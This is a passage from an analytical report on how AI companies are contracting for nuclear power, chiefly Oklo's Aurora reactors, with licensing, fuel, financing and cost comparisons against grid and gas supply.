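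The three plants that owners are now trying to restart closed largely because their electricity was too expensive. In Iowa, replacing the Duane Arnold plant with cheaper sources was forecast to save customers $300 million. Google is now backing the plant's restart. The reactors are no cheaper to run than before, but technology companies will pay a premium for large amounts of carbon-free power. This supports Epoch AI's argument that AI companies can outbid other customers for electricity.

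### Amazon, Google and their small reactors

In October 2024 Amazon led a $500 million investment in X-energy, a Maryland company developing an 80-megawatt reactor cooled by helium. Amazon also agreed to pay for early work on a plant in Washington State with Energy Northwest, a group of public utilities that already runs a nuclear plant there. Energy Northwest would own and operate the new reactors. The first four would supply 320 megawatts, which Amazon has the right to buy, and eight more could bring the total to 960 megawatts.

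Amazon and X-energy also set a target of more than 5 gigawatts across the United States by 2039. That would take over sixty reactors, and the target doesn't oblige Amazon to buy their power. In October 2025 Amazon said that it expected construction in Washington to start by the end of the decade and the plant to operate in the 2030s. This is the vaguest of the four schedules. Amazon also has a financial stake in X-energy, so it would profit from X-energy's success with other buyers even if the Washington plant is late.

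Google signed with Kairos Power in the same month. Kairos cools its reactors with molten fluoride salt and fuels them with ceramic-coated particles packed into graphite pebbles. The agreement covers 500 megawatts by 2035, equal to the output of one 50-megawatt plant and six 75-megawatt reactors, the size Kairos wants to sell commercially.

The first plant to sell power, Hermes 2, is in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In August 2025 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, agreed to buy its output of 50 megawatts, which will help supply Google's data centers in Tennessee and Alabama. TVA became the first American utility to sign a purchase agreement for power from an advanced reactor. TVA normally would not have to pay for power that is never delivered, so the main construction risk stays with Kairos. Google's long-term order gives Kairos a reason to take that risk, because later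 reactors could earn back what it spends learning to build the first.

Kairos is also further along in construction than Oklo is in Ohio. It started nuclear construction in May 2025 on Hermes, a smaller test reactor that will produce heat but no electricity. The NRC approved construction of Hermes 2 in November 2024 as a pair of units that would each produce 35 megawatts of heat. Kairos later changed the design to supply 50 megawatts of electricity and broke ground in April 2026. Its construction permits don't allow it to run the reactors, so it still needs operating licenses for both projects. In early 2026 it was preparing its application for Hermes.

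### How the buyers spread their bets

None of these companies depends on a single reactor design. When Meta announced its deal with Oklo, it also announced agreements with Vistra, which owns several American nuclear plants, and TerraPower, a reactor developer founded by Bill Gates. Vistra agreed to sell Meta about 2.2 gigawatts from two operating plants in Ohio for 20 years. It also plans to increase the capacity of those plants and a third one in Pennsylvania by about 430 megawatts in total, and to sell Meta the added power. Only the increase is new supply, but Meta can rely on the existing reactors while it waits for Oklo.

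The TerraPower deal resembles the one with Oklo. Meta will fund early development of two Natrium reactors and hold rights to the energy from up to six more. The forum post *OKLO signs deal with META*, which repeats the announced terms, gives 690 megawatts for the first two, with delivery as early as 2032, and 2.1 gigawatts for the rest by 2035. World Nuclear News' *Meta announces 'landmark' agreements for new nuclear* quotes TerraPower's chief executive, Chris Levesque, calling it a "historic multi-unit delivery agreement". As of January 2026, the companies had not chosen a site for any of the eight reactors. TerraPower was further along in licensing than Oklo, because the NRC had finished its safety evaluation of the first Natrium, in Wyoming. TerraPower expected to complete that plant in 2030.

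Aurora and Natrium are both sodium-cooled fast reactors that need HALEU, so a shortage of that fuel could delay both. It would also hurt Kairos and X-energy. Meta's contract with Vistra does not carry this risk because Vistra's reactors use ordinary fuel.

Google has gone further with existing plants, agreeing in October 2026 to buy power for 20 years from capacity increases, or uprates, at 11 of Constellation's reactors. The reactors are spread over six plants in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. In Google's statement *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants*, Corio (2026) says the uprates will add 890 megawatts before the end of 2032, years sooner than a new large reactor could.

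Constellation will spend $4.3 billion on the upgrades, a figure that Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* gives as the size of the deal. Google will pay for the power over the life of the contract, and its promise to buy lets Constellation justify the investment. The first added power should arrive in 2028, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Constellation's $4.3B uprate deal* (2026). Even uprates are not especially cheap, at about $4,800 per kilowatt of new capacity.

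Amazon signed a similar 20-year agreement with Constellation within a week of Google's. *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM* (Walton, 2026) puts the two deals at almost 1.1 gigawatts combined, which leaves about 200 megawatts for Amazon. That is much less than Amazon's 5-gigawatt target with X-energy, but Constellation can supply it from reactors that are already running.

### How confident the buyers are in new designs

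The size of a deal is a poor measure of a buyer's confidence. Meta's agreements with Vistra, Oklo and TerraPower total about 6.6 gigawatts, and more than half of that, 4 gigawatts, would come from new reactors. But the 20-year purchase contracts are for Vistra's power. In the TerraPower deal, Meta is funding early work on only a quarter of the capacity, and it can decide about the other six reactors after seeing how the first two go.

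Google's commitments lean even more heavily toward existing reactors. Google says its agreements for uprates and restarts will enable more than 1.5 gigawatts of capacity. The only Kairos plant with a power purchase agreement would supply 50 megawatts, about one thirtieth as much, and the buyer is TVA rather than Google.

This pattern could simply reflect what is for sale. A developer that has never built its reactor can't reliably quote a price or a delivery date, so a buyer would be foolish to sign a firm contract for sixteen reactors, even if it liked the design. Owners of existing plants can offer a firm price and date now. The buyers' caution is therefore weaker evidence against small reactors than it first appears.

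Still, Meta and Amazon have put money into new designs well before they can expect any electricity, probably because they consider small reactors a risk worth taking for the 2030s and want early access if the reactors work. Their data centers do not depend on that outcome. If Oklo's Ohio campus is several years late, Meta may lose some of its prepayment, but it will still have Vistra's reactors and the rest of the grid to draw on. Oklo would have far fewer alternatives, because the campus for Meta is its largest project with a paying customer.

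## Whether small reactors can arrive in time, and at what cost

Whether a reactor arrives in time depends on which data centers it would serve. Only plants already under construction can help before 2030, and Aurora-INL is Oklo's only one. Between 2030 and 2035, Oklo could supply data centers that Meta and others are planning now, if the Ohio campus stays roughly on schedule. After 2035, there would be time to build many copies of a working design, but many customers may have settled for gas or a grid connection by then.

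### Licensing

The NRC accepted Oklo's application for the original 1.5-megawatt Aurora for review in June 2020 and denied it in January 2022. It said Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and which of the plant's systems mattered for safety. The commission ended the review without deciding whether the design was safe, and it left Oklo free to apply again.

Oklo's target date for its first plant has moved several times. When it announced its merger in 2023, it aimed for 2026 or 2027. By the summer of 2025, it aimed to begin commercial operation between late 2027 and early 2028, according to World Nuclear News' *Oklo selects constructor for first Aurora powerhouse*. Oklo now expects 2028 or 2029. The target has slipped by about two years in a little over three, so each year of work has brought the plant only about five months closer. At that rate, it would start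 in 2032. This projection is crude, because Oklo also switched to a much larger reactor during those years and probably won't do so again before the first one is built.

The DOE set up its pilot program to speed things up, aiming to bring at least three test reactors to criticality by July 4, 2026. World Nuclear News' *Licensing of Oklo pilot reactor facilities advances* reports that Oklo signed an agreement setting the terms of its participation and that the DOE approved a safety design agreement for Aurora-INL. Seattle DJC's *DOE approves safety analysis for Oklo's Aurora powerhouse in Idaho* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the DOE also approved the plant's preliminary documented safety analysis, which identifies what could go wrong and how the plant would prevent or contain it. Before Aurora-INL can start, Oklo must produce a final version of the analysis that matches the finished plant,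 and the DOE must check that the equipment and staff are ready.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists is a prominent critic of this route. Congress created the NRC in the 1970s because the Atomic Energy Commission had been both promoting nuclear power and judging its safety. Critics say the DOE is now in the same position, and that its reviews are less open to the public. The objection is serious in Oklo's case because the DOE also provided the site and the fuel. But the DOE and its predecessors ran EBR-II for 30 years, so the department knows sodium-cooled reactors well, whereas the NRC has mostly regulated water-cooled ones.

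Even with DOE authorization, Oklo would need the NRC's approval for commercial operation, which it plans to seek afterward. The NRC would have to accept an application, complete safety and environmental reviews and issue an operating license. A reactor that starts in 2028 could therefore be running but not yet selling power commercially.

Oklo is confident about this step. On a late 2025 investor call, it said an NRC readiness assessment of the first part of its new application had found no gaps that would keep the commission from accepting it for review (AllMind's *Q3 2025 Oklo Inc Earnings Call & Business Update* (2025)). Acceptance for review is a low bar, since the NRC also accepted Oklo's 2020 application. Oklo also expects help from Part 57, a proposed set of simpler NRC rules for small reactors. In spring 2026, it hoped the rules would be available by the end of the year, according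 to a summary of its quarterly call (StatementDog's *Oklo Inc. (OKLO) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿* (2026)).

A working Aurora would give the NRC operating data, which Oklo could not offer in 2020. But the commission might ask for changes to a finished, radioactive plant, which would be far more expensive than changing the design on paper.

### Construction

Oklo has finished one reactor, Groves, in Lockhart, Texas. It reached criticality on August 5, 2026, 11 months after groundbreaking. Groves missed the July 4 goal by a month but was the fifth reactor in the pilot program to reach criticality and the first on private land (Patel, 2026, *Oklo's Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality*). On November 11, the DOE cleared it for unrestricted operations.

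This is good evidence that Oklo can take a project through DOE authorization, obtain fuel and get a reactor built quickly, but it is much weaker evidence about Aurora. Groves makes radioactive isotopes for uses such as medicine and research, not power for sale. Its core sits in a pool of water, which cools it and shields the people working above. Reactors of this kind run at low temperature and pressure, and engineers have been building them since the 1950s. Aurora needs a vessel of molten sodium, steam generators that keep the sodium away from water, and a turbine, so the eleven months for Groves can't be used to estimate how long Aurora will take.

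Siemens Energy is already making the turbine and generator for Aurora-INL at two factories in Germany (Patel, *In a First for Advanced Nuclear*, 2026). The turbine is an established industrial model, so it is one of the less risky parts of the plant. Oklo raised its 2026 capital budget partly to order equipment with long delivery times and to start work on the grid connection. It told investors this was to protect the schedule, not to bring it forward (StatementDog, *Oklo Inc. (OKLO) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026).

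Oklo argues that EBR-II's record lets it build commercial plants without first paying for a demonstration. But EBR-II generated only about 20 megawatts of electricity, roughly a quarter of Aurora's planned output, and nobody has built a reactor like it in the United States for decades. In practice, Aurora-INL will be the demonstration. If Oklo breaks ground in Ohio in 2028, it will have to commit to the first reactors there before it has learned much from running the one in Idaho. Waiting for that experience would make the Ohio reactors less risky but delay them toward the mid-2030s.

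### Fuel

DeWitte told investors in August 2026 that fuel is "one of the most important constraints on deployment" of advanced reactors (AllMind's *Q2 2026 Oklo Inc Earnings Call* (2026)). Oklo has largely solved the supply problem for the first Aurora. It says it has enough material to run Aurora-INL at its full 75 megawatts, drawing on uranium recovered from EBR-II. It still has to turn that uranium into new fuel at a facility in Idaho, which needs its own DOE authorization. World Nuclear News' *Oklo breaks ground for first Aurora powerhouse* reports that Oklo had completed two of the four steps by September 2025.

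The recovered uranium can't supply a fleet of reactors. Oklo's contracts with Centrus cover fuel for up to five Auroras for several years. Five Auroras would produce 375 megawatts, less than a third of the output of the sixteen-reactor Ohio campus. The Centrus fuel also has to supply later Auroras elsewhere and refuel Aurora-INL.

Centrus must also expand its plant before it can deliver. Oklo will pay part of the price in advance to help fund new centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Centrus recently completed and began shipping the first of these. It has $5.4 billion in contracts and commitments for fuel from the new capacity, which helps it finance the expansion but also makes Oklo one customer among several. If the first Ohio reactor starts in 2031 or 2032, deliveries from 2029 would leave time to fabricate the fuel, and even a year's delay might do little harm. Oklo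 has not yet announced fuel contracts for the other eleven reactors.

Oklo proposes using surplus plutonium from the government's stockpile as a stopgap. A fast reactor can use plutonium in place of much of its enriched uranium, and Oklo estimates that 20 tons of plutonium would replace 160 to 200 tons of HALEU. If a first core needs about five tons of HALEU, as the size of the EBR-II award suggests, this much plutonium would be enough to start more than thirty Auroras. As of August 2026, however, Oklo was still negotiating with the DOE over when it might receive any. Plutonium can also be used in nuclear weapons, so using it as fuel would require heavier security and draw more political opposition.

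### Oklo's finances

Oklo has more money than most companies at its stage. It holds $3.1 billion in cash and securities, compared with about $1.9 billion for NuScale, according to Prior (2026), in *Oklo (NYSE: OKLO) Secures DOE Clearance And Fuel Deal*. In the first nine months of the year, Oklo spent $110.9 million on operations and $280.9 million on capital investment. For the full year, it expects to spend $120 million to $150 million on operations and $400 million to $500 million on capital investment. At that rate, the money would last about five or six years.

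Oklo's spending will probably rise, because the company has not yet started to build in Ohio. *Oklo (NYSE: OKLO) Faces A $6.3 Billion Funding Gap* (Scott, 2026) reports that analysts expect Oklo to use about $6.3 billion in cash between 2026 and 2030. The headline overstates the gap, which is about $2.8 billion after subtracting what Oklo had already spent by September and the cash it still held. Oklo raised almost that much by selling shares in 2026, but the lower its share price, the more of the company it has to sell to raise the same amount.

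DeWitte has suggested that outside investors could fund a larger share of the plants while Oklo earns money from fuel, operation and recycling. Shareholders would then have to provide less of the money, but outside investors may wait until Oklo has a binding power purchase agreement.

The most useful missing number is the total cost of Aurora-INL, which Oklo had not published as of early December 2026. In August, Oklo said it would provide an update by the end of the year, after further work with Kiewit, its lead construction contractor. Without a total, outsiders can only estimate Aurora's cost from other reactors.

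### What a comparable reactor would cost

In 2023, NuScale and a group of western utilities canceled what would have been one of the first American small reactor plants. The projected price of its power had risen from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour before construction began. *Techno-Economic Boundary Analysis of Small Modular Reactor Cogeneration for Hyperscale Data Center* (Li, She and Zhang, 2026) compares reactor power with grid power for a data center. It models a 200-megawatt site in Houston with its own BWRX-300, a 300-megawatt water-cooled reactor designed by GE-Hitachi.

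The researchers simulated every hour of a year. The reactor supplied the data center and sold its surplus to the Texas grid, and the data center bought grid power while the reactor was shut down for maintenance. In a second version, steam from the reactor also drove some of the cooling. For each option they added up the yearly cost of construction, operation and fuel, then subtracted power sales and a federal tax credit. They compared the result with buying all the electricity from the grid:

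grid-cost margin = 1 − (yearly cost of the option ÷ yearly cost of grid supply)

At 2023 prices, grid supply cost $75.9 million a year. With a mid-range construction cost of $7,615 per kilowatt, the reactor cost $117.5 million a year, or 54.9% more than the grid. Adding steam-driven cooling raised this to $127.2 million, or 67.7% more than the grid, because the extra equipment cost more than the electricity it saved. A gas plant at the site cost $55.6 million a year.

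Construction cost matters most. At the study's interest rate of 6.7% and 40-year recovery period, each additional $1,000 per kilowatt adds about $22 million a year. The reactor matches the cost of grid power at about $5,700 per kilowatt, or $5,250 with steam-driven cooling. Raising the interest rate from 5% to 10% increased the premium over grid power for the version with cooling from about 26% to 157%.

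The table applies the study's construction costs to Oklo's plans. The last two columns are simple multiplication, not estimates of what Aurora will cost.

| Construction cost per kW | Basis | Yearly cost compared with the grid in 2023 | One 75 MW plant | 1,200 MW campus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $14,700 | Budget for a first unit in Ontario | 258–271% higher | $1.1 billion | $17.6 billion |
| $7,615 | Mid-range US laboratory estimate | 55–68% higher | $570 million | $9.1 billion |
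| $5,250–5,700 | Break-even point | Equal | $390–430 million | $6.3–6.8 billion |
| $2,250 | GE-Hitachi's long-run target | 86–99% lower | $170 million | $2.7 billion |

Even at the mid-range cost, Oklo's $3.1 billion would build only five Auroras and leave nothing for fuel or staff. At the cost of the Ontario unit, it would build fewer than three.

The bottom row's favorable result for small reactors depends heavily on the year. The modeled reactor can produce about three times what the data center's computers use on average, so it sells most of its output. At 2023 prices, those sales and the tax credit covered nearly all of the plant's cost, leaving a net cost of about $1 million a year. In 2024, Texas power was much cheaper, so the reactor earned less from its sales and its net cost rose to about $37 million, while the cost of buying everything from the grid fell to $36.5 million. The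 version with steam-driven cooling cost 34.8% more than the grid that year. In 2022, when gas and electricity were expensive, both versions would have earned more than they cost. The $2,250 figure is a manufacturer's target, which Li and colleagues treat as the lowest plausible cost.

A row of Auroras would depend less on power sales, because Oklo could match the number of reactors to the data center. When the researchers tripled the size of the data center, the premium for the version with cooling fell from 67.7% to 31.1%. Their grid figure also leaves out connection charges and the cost of waiting for a connection, so it understates the cost of grid power for many developers. But Aurora is a quarter of the BWRX-300's size, and small plants usually cost more per kilowatt because the work of licensing, designing and guarding them does not shrink in proportion. Another disadvantage is that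 Aurora needs HALEU rather than ordinary fuel.

AI companies might pay the premium. Epoch AI argued that they could afford a tripling of power prices, and power from a mid-range reactor would cost about 1.5 to 1.7 times as much as grid power. Power from a reactor as expensive as the Ontario unit would cost more than 3.5 times as much. Oklo's first few plants can therefore be expensive and still find buyers, but probably not if they cost as much as first units have tended to. The buyers would also have to prefer reactors to on-site gas, which was cheaper than the grid in the 2023 model. A carbon price of $53 to $64 a ton would make power from the mid-range reactor cost the same as grid power, assuming the plant gets credit for the emissions avoided by the power it sells.

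### How much electricity this would add

Under the IEA's projection, data centers worldwide will use 515 terawatt-hours more in 2030 than in 2025. Aurora-INL would generate 0.59 terawatt-hours a year at a 90% capacity factor, so meeting the whole increase would take about 870 reactors of its size.

From 2030 to 2035, fuel partly limits how much power Oklo can supply. Aurora-INL and the five reactors covered by the Centrus contracts would generate about 3.5 terawatt-hours a year. All sixteen reactors in Ohio would generate about 9.5 terawatt-hours, or 1.8% of the projected increase, but Oklo does not plan to finish them until 2034. Data centers will probably use more electricity by then than in 2030, so the campus's share of the growth would be less than 1.8%.

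The same campus is large for a single customer, because its average output of about 1.08 gigawatts would be enough for one very large AI data center.
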